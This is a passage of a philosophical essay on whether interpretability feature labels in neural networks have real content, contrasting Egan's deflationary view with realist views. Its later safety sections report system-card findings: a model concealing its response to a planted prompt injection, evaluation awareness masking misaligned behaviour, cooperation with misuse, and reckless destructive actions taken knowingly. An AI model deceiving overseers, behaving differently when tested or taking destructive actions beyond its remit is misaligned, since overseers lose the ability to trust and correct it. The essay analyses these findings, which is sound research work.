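Matthen imagines someone looking at a ball. Her visual system computes a result, C, from the light that reaches her eyes. Under the right lighting, an object that isn't a ball could produce the same light, and her visual system would compute C again by the same steps. If she took this object for a ball, she would be mistaken, but analyzing the computation alone would not reveal the mistake.

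Matthen finds the missing standard in how people respond to things that produce C. They cup their hands when they reach for one, and they expect it to roll when they see it on a slope. They have learned that spheres roll, not that things that produce C roll, and they can tell a sphere from a lookalike without using their eyes. So they must expect the thing to roll because they take it to be a sphere.

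Matthen adds that the link between C and spheres has to be innate, and suggests a way to test this. Round things look and behave differently in the Arctic, on the prairie and in a rainforest. If children in all these places came to treat C as a sign of a sphere, even with little experience of spheres, the link would probably be innate. He concludes that the content *sphere* explains both why people use their visual ability as they do and why it usually works.

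Egan's *Explaining Representation* gives a general answer, though it does not discuss the sphere. Her theory already includes facts about the environment that explain why computing a function helps an organism. She adds that a computational theory doesn't have to answer every question about an ability. Explaining why people have the motor system they do also takes evolutionary biology, which explains why some animals have compound eyes without mentioning representation. She suspects that Matthen really wants the theory to include what seeing is like. In her view, conscious experience can have content even if the unconscious states that produce it have none of their own.

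We can apply her answer to the sphere. C causes the hands to cup. It also activates an internal state that touching a ball would activate, and this state produces the expectation of rolling. Both responses usually work because the things that produce C are usually spheres. They fail with the lighting trick because that correlation doesn't hold. We can explain the successes and the failure this way without claiming that C means "sphere".

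Matthen could reply that Egan's account leaves a coincidence unexplained. Cupping the hands and expecting something to roll are quite different responses, yet both suit spheres. Evolution and learning can explain this, since they preserved responses that worked, and these worked because there were spheres. Egan therefore needs the history of the responses as well as the present correlation. Shea relies on the same history, and Egan can include it in the theory proper without calling any of it content.

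### Errors that carry over from one network to another

Facchin objects that mathematical content can explain successes and failures only where the failures systematically match errors in the computed numbers. In the reaching example, the brain has to compute that the hand should move by (3, 4). If it computes (6, 8) instead, the hand goes twice as far as it should. If it computes (3, 5), the hand goes too far in one direction only. Facchin argues that adversarial examples cause failures where there is no such match.

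An adversarial example is an input altered slightly to make a network misclassify it. The network is usually very confident in its wrong answer, although people can't see that anything has changed. Sometimes changing a single pixel is enough. An altered picture that fools one network is also likely to make others give the same wrong answer, even if they have different weights and a different number of layers. Since the networks' mathematical contents differ, Facchin concludes that those contents can't explain the shared error.

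Facchin also rules out Egan's idea that content is a placeholder for a theory nobody has yet. Engineers build these image classifiers to compute a known function, from pixel values to a probability for each label, yet adversarial examples came as a surprise and researchers still had to explain them. According to Facchin, their proposed explanations rely on content about the world.

He takes one explanation from Zhou and Firestone, who in 2019 showed people adversarial images and asked which label a machine would choose. People picked the machine's label at rates well above chance. Zhou and Firestone suggested that networks don't distinguish between looking like something and appearing to be that thing, as people do when they see that a plush tiger looks like a tiger but don't take it for one.

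His other explanation comes from Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They trace the errors to what they call non-robust features, which are patterns in the data that predict the right label very well but are brittle and mean nothing to people.

An invented case shows how such a pattern could fool two different networks. Suppose every picture has 10,000 pixels, with brightness from 0 to 1, and each pixel is on average 0.01 brighter in photographs of cats than in photographs of dogs. Nobody could see this, because each pixel varies by about 0.2 from picture to picture. But if the pixels vary independently, the differences add up faster than the random variation does:

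$$10{,}000 \times 0.01 = 100 \qquad\text{against}\qquad 0.2 \times \sqrt{10{,}000} = 20$$

A classifier that only adds up the brightness of all the pixels would get over 99% of pictures right, and one that adds up only every second pixel would get about 96% right. If we brighten every pixel in a typical dog photograph by 0.01, it looks the same to us, but both classifiers label it a cat.

The two classifiers have different weights but make the same error, as in Facchin's argument. We can explain the error by what each one computes and the fact that cat photographs are slightly brighter. That fact is a correlation, so it belongs to Egan's ecological component. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) explains in the same way why real adversarial examples transfer between networks. Different networks learn the same patterns because those patterns are reliably present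 in real-world data and help to predict the labels.

Facchin doubts this answer because, he says, a classifier's only contact with the world is its training data, and the errors still transfer when the training set changes. But two collections of cat and dog photographs can contain the same faint pattern, just as two collections of photographs of the bridge will both show it as orange. Facchin would be right if the errors came from quirks of one training set, but the 2020 paper rules that out.

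He also points out that Ilyas and colleagues define robustness by a human idea of which pictures are similar. They do, and they describe adversarial examples as a mismatch between this idea and the geometry of the data. But the idea explains why people call the network's answer an error and find it strange. The answer itself depends on the brightness, and would be the same if people had sharper eyes. Egan can accept human content here, because she has always said that people use content to describe what they want explained.

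Zhou and Firestone's explanation also works without attributing content to the network. A classifier is a function that must divide its probability among the labels on a fixed list. If the list includes "tiger" but not "toy that looks like a tiger", the classifier has no output for the distinction people make between the two.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) later attributed the errors to another cause, superposition. If two of a network's directions are not quite at right angles, a small push along one also changes the value of the other, and many such changes could add up. That would be an explanation in terms of vehicles, so it would help Facchin even less.

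He credits a reviewer of his paper with an objection that is more difficult for Egan. If part of someone's brain miscalculates the square root of 75, that explains why she misses a cup she reaches for only if the number estimates something relevant, such as the cup's distance. Every mathematical explanation of a failed action has this gap, so the objection applies far beyond adversarial examples.

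Facchin is right that the numbers alone are not enough, but Egan never claimed that they were. Egan can add that the state normally correlates with the cup's distance and that the arm uses it to set how far to reach, so a wrong value makes the arm reach too far or not far enough. Calling the state "an estimate of distance" gives the same explanation in fewer words.

### Cells that compute the same function

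Heemskerk accepts Egan's conditions for including content in the theory proper. Scientists must use the content to distinguish one state from another, so that a change in content would change the system. The content must also depend on a natural relation between the state and the world, not on what helps scientists communicate. Heemskerk argues that the content in Chang and Tsao's 2017 study of face recognition meets both conditions.

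Chang and Tsao recorded from cells in the brains of macaques. They marked landmarks, such as points on the hairline and the eyes, on 200 photographs of faces, and reduced the positions to 25 numbers that capture most of the variation in shape. Another 25 numbers describe appearance, such as the texture and hue of the skin. A face is therefore a vector *x* of 50 numbers. Each cell has its own vector *a*, the axis along which its firing changes, and its response is roughly

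$$r = a \cdot x$$

Some cells respond mainly to shape and others mainly to appearance. For example, a face might be described by two shape numbers followed by two appearance numbers, (2, 1, 3, 1). A shape cell with the axis (0.6, 0.8, 0, 0) gives 1.2 + 0.8 = 2, and an appearance cell with the axis (0, 0, 0.6, 0.8) gives 1.8 + 0.8 = 2.6. If the skin's texture changes so that the 3 becomes a 4, the shape cell still gives 2, but the appearance cell gives 3.2.

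Heemskerk says both kinds of cell compute the same function, because both multiply corresponding numbers and add up the products. Both kinds also occur in both of the brain areas that Chang and Tsao studied, so location doesn't distinguish them. They differ in the information they carry, which is about shape for one kind and appearance for the other. Heemskerk concludes that content plays the explanatory role that Egan reserves for mathematics.

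One reply is that the cells compute different functions. They do the same type of calculation but with different axes, so they give different results for the same face. Heemskerk anticipates this reply and says that no mathematical principle determines the numbers in an axis, because the researchers get them from what the cell responds to. Without that information, the numbers would be arbitrary and would not help explain face recognition.

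He's right that they need the information. But how a cell responds when a hairline moves is a causal fact, and Egan allowed for such facts in her reply to Mace and Roskies about experimental variables. The theory proper can state that the first 25 numbers measure the positions of landmarks, that a certain cell's firing depends on them, and that other parts of the brain use the firing to recognize faces. Heemskerk still has to show that the cell has a content beyond these facts.

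His answer depends on decoding, or recovering information from a cell's activity. De-Wit and colleagues argued in 2016 that neuroscientists should ask what the rest of the brain can recover, instead of studying what they themselves can recover from a recording. The two can differ, and a 2018 study by Grootswagers and colleagues found that only some of the information researchers could decode was statistically related to behaviour.

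In an example adapted from Heemskerk, a neuron fires 50 times a second when an animal sees green and 100 times when it sees blue. A researcher with a good instrument can tell which colour the animal is seeing. But if the neurons that receive the signal respond to every rate above 50 as they do to 50, the animal's brain can't. Heemskerk says the neuron then doesn't represent the difference between green and blue for the animal. What a neuron can detect and what later neurons can decode both limit its content, regardless of what a researcher finds convenient.

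This improves on bare correlation. Faces correlate with hands, for example, but the cells for facial shape don't detect hands or pass on information about them. It also weakens Egan's claim that researchers choose between the remaining contents according to their purposes, since what the brain can detect and use already excludes many of them. But the contents that remain still rest on correlations, and Egan's theory can specify which correlations the system can detect and use.

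Heemskerk uses a thought experiment to argue that a change in content would change the system. Suppose all faces became as flat as a mannequin's, and each emitted its own sound, which the same cells now detected. The animal would either stop recognizing faces or recognize them in a new way, so the system would change in both cases. But what makes the cells fire would also have changed, so we can't tell whether the change in the system depends on content or only on causes.

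Heemskerk draws three principles from Chang and Tsao's face study for finding research in which content is part of the theory. The research should propose what the system itself can decode, describe the content in technical terms that allow precise experiments, and concern an ability directed at the outside world, such as recognizing faces. He applies these principles strictly enough to concede that describing the cells in the study as representing faces is only a gloss, because Chang and Tsao define "shape" exactly but never define "face".

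By that standard, most feature labels are glosses too. "Golden Gate Bridge" is an ordinary phrase that Templeton and colleagues chose after reading passages. Their four-point scale measures how well a passage fits the phrase but relies on the phrase's everyday meaning. They also didn't trace what later layers recover from the feature. A label such as "the subject is plural" has a better chance of being real content, because grammarians can define it precisely and researchers can test whether a model uses the information. So even if Heemskerk's defence of content succeeds for the face cells, it gives little support to the millions of labels that automatic methods produce.

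### What a steering result shows

Steering seems to offer a more direct test. In its simplest form, researchers add a multiple of a feature's direction *d* to the model's activation vector *x*:

$$x' = x + \alpha d$$

The number α sets the strength, and the model computes the rest of its answer from *x*′. The label isn't part of this calculation, so it affects only what the researchers expect. If Templeton and colleagues had mistakenly labelled the bridge feature "fog", they would have wrongly predicted replies about fog.

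A successful steering experiment is evidence that the direction affects the output and that the label predicts how. It is weak evidence against any rival label that makes the same prediction. For example, "The Golden Gate Bridge", "San Francisco's most famous sight" and "words that make the model talk about the bridge" all predict that steering with the direction will make the model talk about the bridge.

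Success also means less if researchers are free to choose complicated interventions. Geiger and colleagues discuss a 2025 proof by Sutter and colleagues that shows why. If any translation between a network and an algorithm is enough for the network to implement it, however complicated the translation, then every network that solves a task and meets some modest conditions implements every algorithm for that task that could fit inside it. The matching interventions would all give the predicted results. Sutter and colleagues proved that these interventions exist but found them very hard to identify in practice.

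Most interpretability research avoids the extreme case by allowing only simple translations, such as rotating the space of activations. A single direction in an autoencoder is simpler still. But a researcher who searches through millions of directions for one with a certain effect also has a lot of freedom. Geiger and colleagues recommend judging such claims by how well they predict the system's behaviour on new inputs. For a feature label, this means fixing the label first, then testing the feature in contexts that weren't used to choose it.

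### Swapping Texas for California

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from October 2024. They asked it to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it answered "Austin". They wanted to know whether it had first worked out that the state was Texas or had memorized the answer.

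To find out, they trained a substitute for the model's MLP layers. The substitute has 30 million features, only a few of which are active at a time. Unlike a sparse autoencoder, which reconstructs activations, it has to reproduce what these layers compute. They then calculated how strongly each active feature affected the others and the final answer, and added error terms for the activity the substitute fails to reproduce. They also reused the model's attention patterns, which determine how information moves between tokens, without trying to explain them.

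The resulting graph was too large to read, so the researchers removed the less important features and grouped the rest by hand under labels such as "Dallas", "Texas", "capital" and "say Austin". In the simplified graph, "Dallas" activates "Texas", and "Texas" and "capital" together promote "Austin". "Dallas" also promotes "Austin" directly, so the model seems to combine two-step reasoning with a shortcut.

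Since this graph describes the substitute model, Lindsey and colleagues tested it on the real one. They chose the labels and groups before measuring any effects. When they suppressed the "Dallas" group, activity in the "Texas" group fell, and the model named the capitals of other states. When they suppressed the group labelled "say a capital", the model completed the sentence with something other than a capital.

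For the swap, they ran the same analysis on a sentence about the state containing Oakland, which gave them a group of features labelled "California". They then returned to the sentence about Dallas, suppressed the "Texas" group and activated the "California" group. The model answered "Sacramento".

This is better evidence for a label than the Golden Gate steering, because the researchers replaced one step in a chain and left the question unchanged. The model still answered with a capital, but of a different state. Some other effects they measured are less informative, because their method holds the suppressed features fixed up to a chosen layer, so certain effects before that layer have to agree with the graph. Lindsey and colleagues give most weight to the model's actual answers, which don't have this problem.

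Still, we can explain the prediction without the word "California". This group of features had helped produce "Sacramento" on the Oakland sentence. Somebody who knew only that could have guessed that they would do the same in a nearly identical sentence. The label makes the guess easier to think of, but it isn't necessary for this one experiment.

The labels also leave out a good deal. One of the "Texas" features responds to text about law and government in Texas, which hardly matters to a question about a capital. Lindsey and colleagues group it with the other "Texas" features because of its role in this answer, and note that its connection to law could matter for another prompt. They describe the short labels as "very rough interpretations". In some further swaps, where the new features didn't stand for a US state, they had to activate those features more strongly before the answer changed,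 which nobody could have predicted from the labels alone.

Another kind of feature is active just before the model says "Austin", but makes "Austin" *less* likely. The researchers suspect that such features regulate the model's confidence. A label such as "about to say Austin" would accurately describe when the feature is active but misstate its effect.

The same paper describes an error that seems to require an explanation in terms of content. By default, features for being unable to answer a question are active in the model, and features for familiar people or things suppress them. This usually works because the model tends to have some information about familiar names. In one case, the model recognized a researcher's name and gave a false answer when asked for a paper by that researcher. The obvious explanation is that it mistakenly represented the answer as known, but we can also say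 that the familiar name suppressed the features for declining to answer even though the model lacked the information it needed.

All these examples are successes for the method. Lindsey and colleagues say it gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even in those cases they explained only a small part of what the model was doing. So the experiments show that labelled steps can predict a model's answers, but not how often they do.

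### Labels that predicted badly

Large-scale tests of labels have found that many predict little. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) provides the clearest early result. It tested the labels that OpenAI had published for neurons in GPT-2, interpreting each label as two claims. The first is that the neuron is active on all text that refers to a certain concept and on no other text. The second is that the model uses the neuron in processing the concept, so changing the neuron should change what the model does with the concept.

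Even the labels GPT-4 was most confident in had many errors on the first claim, and the neurons had little or none of the causal effect the second claim requires. An explainer that had only read passages could convincingly describe a neuron that did almost nothing with the concept. Part of the problem may have been that a single neuron often does several unrelated jobs, which no short label could describe. Huang and colleagues ask whether neurons are the right level of analysis and whether ordinary language is a good medium for explaining them.

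Sparse autoencoders were supposed to supply better units, but *AxBench* (2025), a steering benchmark, found that simpler methods were better at making a model write about a chosen concept. Such a benchmark has to distinguish writing about a concept from repeating its name, so one of the text-generation prompts in *AxBench* calls for a response that includes elements related to the concept but avoids words from the concept's definition where possible.

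A poor steering score can have several causes. The autoencoder may have no direction for the concept. It may have one under a misleading label, so that the researchers steer with the wrong feature. Or the label may describe the feature's inputs correctly while the feature has some other effect on the output. The first would be a failure to find the vehicle, while the other two would be failures to describe it.

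A May 2026 result suggests that selection and labelling were a large part of the problem. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) present *Steering LLMs?* as a partial rebuttal of *AxBench*. They used a supervised procedure to select and label features. With these features, autoencoders came close to the benchmark's reference score for LoRA, a method that adapts a model by training a small number of additional weights. When Jørgensen and Hansen used only the interpretability-based parts of their procedure, the selected features were still "surprisingly causal of their identified labels".

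Better labelling can therefore improve predictions about steering even without a better way to divide up the network, which would be hard to understand if labels were only presentation. But a supervised procedure starts with a concept and searches for a feature that fits it, so we can't infer from its success how reliable a label is when an explainer starts with an arbitrary feature and has to find the concept.

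Steering depends little on content, as the comparison with LoRA also shows. Researchers can train additional weights to make a model write about bridges without identifying any internal state that represents a bridge. If they only wanted to control the output, a label would be useful only when it helped them do so more efficiently or reliably.

### Whether successful prediction favours realism

A variation on the Texas experiment would be a harder test for a label. Researchers could ask for the official flower of the state containing Dallas and activate the "California" features from the Oakland sentence. If the label is right, the answer should change from the bluebonnet to the poppy. The Oakland sentence concerned only a capital, so the features' behavior there gives no reason to expect a poppy. If the swap worked for flowers, governors and rivers, researchers would have used the label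 to predict results they could not have copied from an earlier experiment.

A realist would explain this by saying the features represent California. Egan could say that they are active on text about California, that such text sometimes mentions poppies, and that training adjusted later layers to use the connection. Anyone who knew these facts would expect the same answers. Her explanation is longer, but we can also use it to predict when the swap will fail. If the training text rarely mentioned the state's flower, the later layers might never have learned the connection, and the swap would fail even though the label was correct.

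In Egan's explanation, the word "California" in "text about California" describes the passages, not the feature. This answers the possible objection that she has only moved the label. A botanist can likewise say that a plant grows where the soil contains lime without supposing that the plant represents lime.

Shea bases content on correlations and history, so a theory that lists those facts will make every prediction that follows from the content. If Egan includes the same facts in the theory proper, no steering result can favour Shea's realism over her view. A realist who thinks that content is something more than these facts would need to say what difference it makes to the network, and no experiment so far has needed an additional cause to explain its results.

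Predictive success counts against a looser version of the gloss view, on which a label only has to help readers. Suppose the "California" features affected the network's answers about capitals but not about flowers or governors. "California" would then be too broad, even if every reader found it helpful, and "the state whose capital is Sacramento" would better describe the features' role. Tests like these show which correlations a network uses, so they limit which labels researchers can choose.

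Egan and her realist opponents would therefore make the same predictions about a network, including its mistakes. Both would predict that a familiar name can lead Claude 3.5 Haiku to give a false answer, and that activating the features for being unable to answer would make the model more likely to decline. The realists add that the model's internal state was in error, whereas Egan says that a usually reliable connection failed and that people call this an error because they wanted a true answer.

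## What is lost if the content is not real

Whether Egan or the realists are right seems to matter even if both predict the same behaviour from a network, because people who read feature labels also want to say that a model made a mistake, that it believes or intends something, or that it is safe to release. These claims seem to need real content, though some are easier to defend without it than others.

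### Mistakes by the network

On the deflationary account, a feature's firing is a mistake only relative to a label somebody has chosen. If two labels fit the facts equally well but only one makes a firing a mistake, as might happen with a passage on Alcatraz, neither verdict is the correct one. Egan accepts this kind of result. In a comment under *Symposium*, an online discussion of her book, she writes that mental states might have had different contents if different pragmatic considerations had been behind the attributions.

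Many errors don't depend on feature labels. If Claude writes that Houston is the capital of Texas, the sentence is false because of what the English words mean and where the Texas government is based. Researchers can also notice, without relying on a feature's label, that the feature was inactive on the kind of passage that usually activates it, and look for the cause.

The difference between a lie and an honest mistake is harder to preserve. Suppose a model writes that a safe drug is dangerous. We may want to know whether the model had the facts wrong, or had them right and wrote something else. Egan can treat this as a question about causes. If a direction takes one value on true statements and another on false ones, across many subjects, researchers can check its value while the model writes the sentence. If the direction has the value it normally takes on false statements, the model's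 output departed from a state that reliably tracks the truth.

This works until something depends on the exact label. Imagine that the direction could track either the truth or what most experts believe, and that the experts wrongly think the drug is dangerous. This time the model writes that the drug is safe, while the direction has its usual value for false statements. Under the label "truth", the model wrote something it represented as false, which looks like an attempt to deceive. Under "expert opinion", it only disagreed, correctly, with the experts. If the facts about the network favour neither label, Egan has to accept that this direction can't settle whether the model was trying to deceive, and so does a realist who allows for some indeterminacy.

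### Labels that are bad glosses

If "Golden Gate Bridge" doesn't state a fact about what direction 34M/31164353 represents, it might seem that no label can be wrong. But a label summarizes several claims about causes and correlations, and each of these is true or false. (A chapter title isn't true or false either, but "Bridges" is a bad title for a chapter about tunnels.) For the bridge feature, the claims and the results that would refute them are roughly these:

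| Claim behind the label | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|
| When the feature is strongly active, the passage is usually about the bridge | Many strong activations on other subjects |
| When a passage is about the bridge, the feature is usually active | Many such passages on which it stays silent |
| Words that often accompany the bridge are not enough to activate it | It fires when someone inserts those words into unrelated text |
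| Amplifying it makes the model write about the bridge | A random direction of the same size does this equally well |
| The model uses it to predict text about the bridge | Predictions are just as good without it |
| Training kept it because it helped with passages about the bridge | The improvement came from other passages |

All six claims remain checkable on Egan's view. She gives up only the further claim that the feature means the bridge rather than something else that would pass the same tests.

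Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested the third claim in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, looking at features that seem to track reasoning. Researchers find candidates for such features by comparing a model's activity on text that contains reasoning with its activity on other text. Ma and colleagues suspected that autoencoders favour simple patterns that accompany reasoning, because these stay the same while the reasoning varies from case to case. They inserted a few of the tokens associated with each candidate feature into text that contained no reasoning. Across 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, between 45% and 90% of the candidates became active.

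A few words are enough to activate those features, so "reasoning" is a bad gloss and "words common in reasoning" is a better one. A realist would call the original label false. Either way, researchers should stop citing these features as evidence that a model is reasoning.

### Labels in new conditions

If a gloss suits one dataset, that gives us no reason to trust it on another. For example, *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (Friedman and Duede, 2026) describes a truth classifier that Azaria and Mitchell trained on affirmative statements, whose success did not carry over to negated ones. Bürger and colleagues later concluded that models have two relevant directions, one that separates true from false statements in general and one that also depends on whether the statement is affirmative or negated.

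This could mislead a classifier, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the general direction has the value 1 for every true statement and −1 for every false one, while the other direction has the same values for affirmative statements and the opposite values for negated ones. A classifier trained only on affirmative statements may rely on both directions, because they always agree on those statements. If it gives them weights of 0.4 and 0.6, a true affirmative statement scores 0.4 + 0.6 = 1, but a true negated statement scores 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, so the classifier classifies it as false.

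A realist can say that the network did represent truth and that the classifier picked out the wrong direction. But researchers would learn this from the negated statements, and the same evidence would lead Egan to change the gloss. Real content also does not guarantee that a feature will work in new conditions. On Shea's account, a state can keep its content where the old correlation no longer holds, just as a map still represents a bridge after a flood has carried it away.

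Even if the correlations stay the same, a label can become much less useful when the mix of cases changes. Suppose a feature labelled "deception" fires on 90% of deceptive transcripts and 1% of honest ones. If half the transcripts in a test are deceptive, then

$$P(\text{deceptive}\mid\text{fires}) = \frac{0.9 \times 0.5}{0.9 \times 0.5 + 0.01 \times 0.5} \approx 0.99$$

If only one transcript in 10,000 is deceptive in ordinary use, the same calculation gives about 0.009, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred is correct even though the feature works exactly as before. The calculation does not depend on whether the feature's content is real.

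The deflationary account loses little here, but it suggests that labels should include the conditions in which researchers tested them, as in "truth, in affirmative statements".

### Beliefs, goals and intentions

Even a list of correct feature labels would leave out much of what people want to know about an AI system. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, points out that if the concepts *kill* and *humans* are both active, the system could be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". We need to know which whole propositions the system represents, since these can be true or false. We also need to know its attitude to each one, because believing that an earthquake has happened is very different from having an earthquake as a goal.

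Chalmers therefore proposes a long-term project called thought logging, which would record a system's most relevant attitudes over time. In his chess example, the log contains the goal of winning, a probability of 0.8 that a certain queen move will win, and the goal of making that move. He models the project on a problem that the philosopher David Lewis set in 1974, which was to work out what a man named Karl believes, what he desires and what his words mean, given all the physical facts about him. For an AI system, we would start from the computational facts and any relevant facts about its environment.

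Sparse autoencoders could supply part of such a log. They list the features active on each token without anyone deciding in advance what to look for. But somebody still has to work out how *Australia* and *hot* combine into "Australia is hot". Chalmers sees some promise in work by Feng and colleagues (2024), who trained one probe for names, another for countries and a third for which name goes with which country. Together the probes can decode a proposition such as "Greg lives in Italy". It isn't obvious that any current method could do the same for goals and probabilities.

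He also notices that labels can be ambiguous. Templeton and colleagues found a sycophancy feature that is active when the model flatters someone. But a model can flatter without having any concept of flattery, so the label may describe what the model is doing rather than what any of its states is about.

Egan can accept much of this project, since she already treats belief reports as a way to pick out causes of behaviour. Orlandi objects that we also need to distinguish the belief that it is raining from the hope that it is. Egan could reply that the two have different effects. Someone who believes it is raining takes an umbrella, while someone who hopes so may go to the window to check. The same reply works for a model, since one state may lead it to warn people about an earthquake and another may lead it to try to cause one.

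However, we can't describe these roles without saying what the states are about. As Chalmers puts the usual principle, a system desires *p* roughly when it acts in ways that would bring about *p* if its beliefs were true. On Egan's view, *p* comes from the gloss, so a thought log would be a useful and constrained description of the system, but another log might be just as good.

Chalmers may not mind this much. He suggests attributing "generalized" attitudes that don't require a mind, so that even a thermostat can represent the temperature as 60 degrees and have 70 as its goal. He concedes that an explanation in terms of algorithms will often predict a system's behaviour better, but he defends explanations in terms of attitudes because they are easier for people to understand, capture generalizations, and tell us why a system acted. Egan would agree that they are easier to understand, but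 deny that we need content to capture the generalizations. She does give something up on the third point, since on her account the reason we cite for a model's action is partly our own description of its causes.

Friedman and Duede have a different worry, that researchers are looking for attitudes in the wrong place. They criticize the method of checking an internal state against a list of conditions. On Herrmann and Levinstein's list, for example, internal states count as beliefs if they are generally accurate, fit together coherently, work across different subjects, and guide what the system does.

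Friedman and Duede argue that a state could meet these conditions and still not be a belief. It might be what the philosopher Michael Bratman calls acceptance, treating something as settled for the purpose of acting. A lawyer can accept that a client is innocent during a trial without believing it. Beliefs respond to evidence and stay the same across contexts, whereas acceptance varies with what is at stake. To tell them apart, we have to change the stakes and see whether the behavior changes. For example, a model that manages files might delete a folder of holiday photos on the assumption that a backup exists, but check for the backup first if the folder contains medical records. A probe that finds "a backup exists" in the activations both times would not detect this difference.

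The same problem affects intentions. When Claude writes a rhyming couplet, it can settle on "hat" as the last word but still produce a line that would also work with "cat". Williams thinks such findings are in tension with the commitment that human intentions involve. Friedman and Duede reply that people often carry out one plan while leaving a second open, so "cat" may be a fallback. They think we need to observe the model in a wider range of situations to tell whether it is.

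Friedman and Duede take their model from neuroscience. Weakly electric fish change the electric fields they produce to avoid jamming one another, and researchers first studied this by applying signals to the whole fish. When the researchers watched the fish hunt, they realized that signals this broad mostly came from other fish, while prey produced narrow ones. Tests with narrow signals then revealed a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed. For language models, Friedman and Duede recommend varying the training, standing instructions, prompts, available tools and earlier conversation. They think researchers can do this while largely setting aside whether models have mental states.

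This advice fits Egan's account, which starts from something a system can do and then looks for the mechanism. It also gives researchers a way to choose between descriptions of a model's goals that agree in every case so far. But a model that behaves well only when it is being tested will look safe in every behavioural test it recognizes, which is partly why researchers turn to internal features.

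### Safety claims

Developers already cite labelled features when they assess a model's safety. Anthropic did so in the system card for Claude Opus 4.5, its late 2025 report on its tests of the model. In one test, an automated auditor gave an early version of the model fake search results in which Anthropic had apparently disbanded its interpretability team. The model didn't mention the results and gave the user an answer that contradicted them.

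To find out why, the researchers looked at the active features in a sparse autoencoder with about 3 million features. A feature related to prompt injections, which are attempts to manipulate a model through text planted in the material it reads, was active on the fake results. Another, for ignoring prompt injections, became active before the reply. Features the researchers labelled "holding back one's true thoughts" and "fake explanations" were also active. They took the features to suggest that the model had recognized a prompt injection and "internally regarded" its silence as a form of concealment or deception. They found a similar pattern in several training transcripts, including one in which the model ignored a planted instruction to write in capitals.

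We can restate the finding without the labels. One direction that is most active on attempts to override a model's instructions was also active on the fake search results. Another direction was active when the model left those results out, and it is most active on passages that a human reader would describe as people hiding their thoughts. Anyone can see the omission in the transcript. All of this would be true even if no feature had real content, and it is enough to justify Anthropic's recommendation to investigate how it trains models to resist prompt injections.

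Even a realist would need more evidence to claim that the model *regarded* its silence as concealment. A feature that really represented concealment might be active because the model was concealing something, because it expected an accusation, or because the subject was relevant in some other way. As Chalmers would say, the label gives us only a concept, which doesn't establish the attitude that the safety claim needs.

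Anthropic also collected evidence that doesn't depend on feature labels. It had the model continue the transcript in other voices, such as that of someone writing an analysis of the conversation. In 12 of 30 such analyses, the model mentioned that the reply could count as uncooperative or deceptive. These analyses are in English, so we can understand them without a gloss. They show that the model connects this kind of silence with deception, but they don't show that the connection influenced the original reply.

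The choice of label matters more in another finding from the same card. A feature labelled "fraud/deception" is active on descriptions of scams, often ones in which someone assumes a false identity, and it makes words like "fake" and "disguise" more likely. It was also active when users asked the model to play a human character, including in a harmless exercise for training call-centre staff. Anthropic found this somewhat concerning and warned that training models to play human roles might reinforce internal representations of fraud.

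But the feature's label could also be "someone presenting themselves as something they are not". That label fits the scams, the output words and the role play, and under it the feature fires accurately on the harmless exercise, which is not very alarming. Neither label settles whether training a model on role play makes it more likely to deceive people in other situations. Researchers can test that by training a model on role play and measuring how often it deceives.

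Features labeled as evaluation awareness matter most, because developers use them to estimate how a model will behave when it isn't being tested. *Tim Hua's Shortform* summarizes an early case in which features related to evaluations activated more often as Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5, and steering against evaluation awareness sometimes made misaligned responses more common.

Anthropic suppressed directions of this sort in Opus 4.5 and compared the effects with those of suppressing random ones. In a test that tempts the model to commit blackmail, suppressing some of the directions made harmful actions slightly more common, but suppressing random ones did not. In two other tests of harmful behaviour, the rate did not change. In tests of sycophancy and deception, suppressing several of the directions made the model's behaviour worse, suppressing others improved it, and suppressing random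 directions sometimes had effects of similar size. Anthropic concluded that awareness of being tested was unlikely to have a severe effect on the sycophancy and deception results.

We can describe these effects without any labels, as changes in behaviour after subtracting certain vectors. But we need the labels to infer how the model behaves in ordinary use. If the vectors track signs of a test, subtracting them may make the model behave roughly as it would with real users, but if they track something else, we learn much less about that behaviour from the experiment.

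This problem arose again with the next model. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes Anthropic's finding that suppressing evaluation awareness modestly increased some misaligned behaviour, particularly cooperation with misuse. Anthropic offered two interpretations. The model might be more willing to help with misuse in real conditions than the tests suggested. Or considering whether a request is a test might be part of how it recognizes misuse, in which case it would do the same with real users. Mowshowitz comments that this should not be so difficult to test. One could measure how active the suppressed directions are on real attempts at misuse that contain no signs of a test. If they are just as active there, "suspicious request" is a better label than "being tested", and the second interpretation becomes more likely.

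The label therefore matters a great deal for safety, but only because of correlations that researchers can measure. In the Opus 4.6 card, Anthropic describes sparse autoencoder features as "practical tools for investigating model behavior", a description Egan could accept.

Anthropic's later *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 goes further. It reports that the model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals, and that interpretability analyses indicate "it is aware that these actions are transgressive". If feature labels are only a gloss, this means at most that internal activity which normally accompanies transgression also occurred during these actions, and perhaps influenced them. That would still be useful for detecting such actions, but it would not establish the kind of awareness we assume when we blame a person for knowingly doing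 wrong.

A related criticism of Claude Opus 4.8's system card concerns construct validity (whether a test measures what its name suggests). *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* argues that the card states some verdicts more confidently than its methods warrant, partly because the evaluators come largely from the same model family. Their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. The same could happen with feature labels if one Claude model writes them and another checks them.

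### Whether science could show that content is unreal

So far the losses have been modest, assuming that Egan is entitled to leave content out of the facts. Chirimuuta argues that science can't entitle Egan to do this. She borrows two distinctions from the philosopher Wilfrid Sellars. The first is between the scientific picture of the world and the ordinary one, in which people have thoughts and act for reasons. The second is between the space of causes, where one event brings about another, and the space of reasons, where one thought justifies another.

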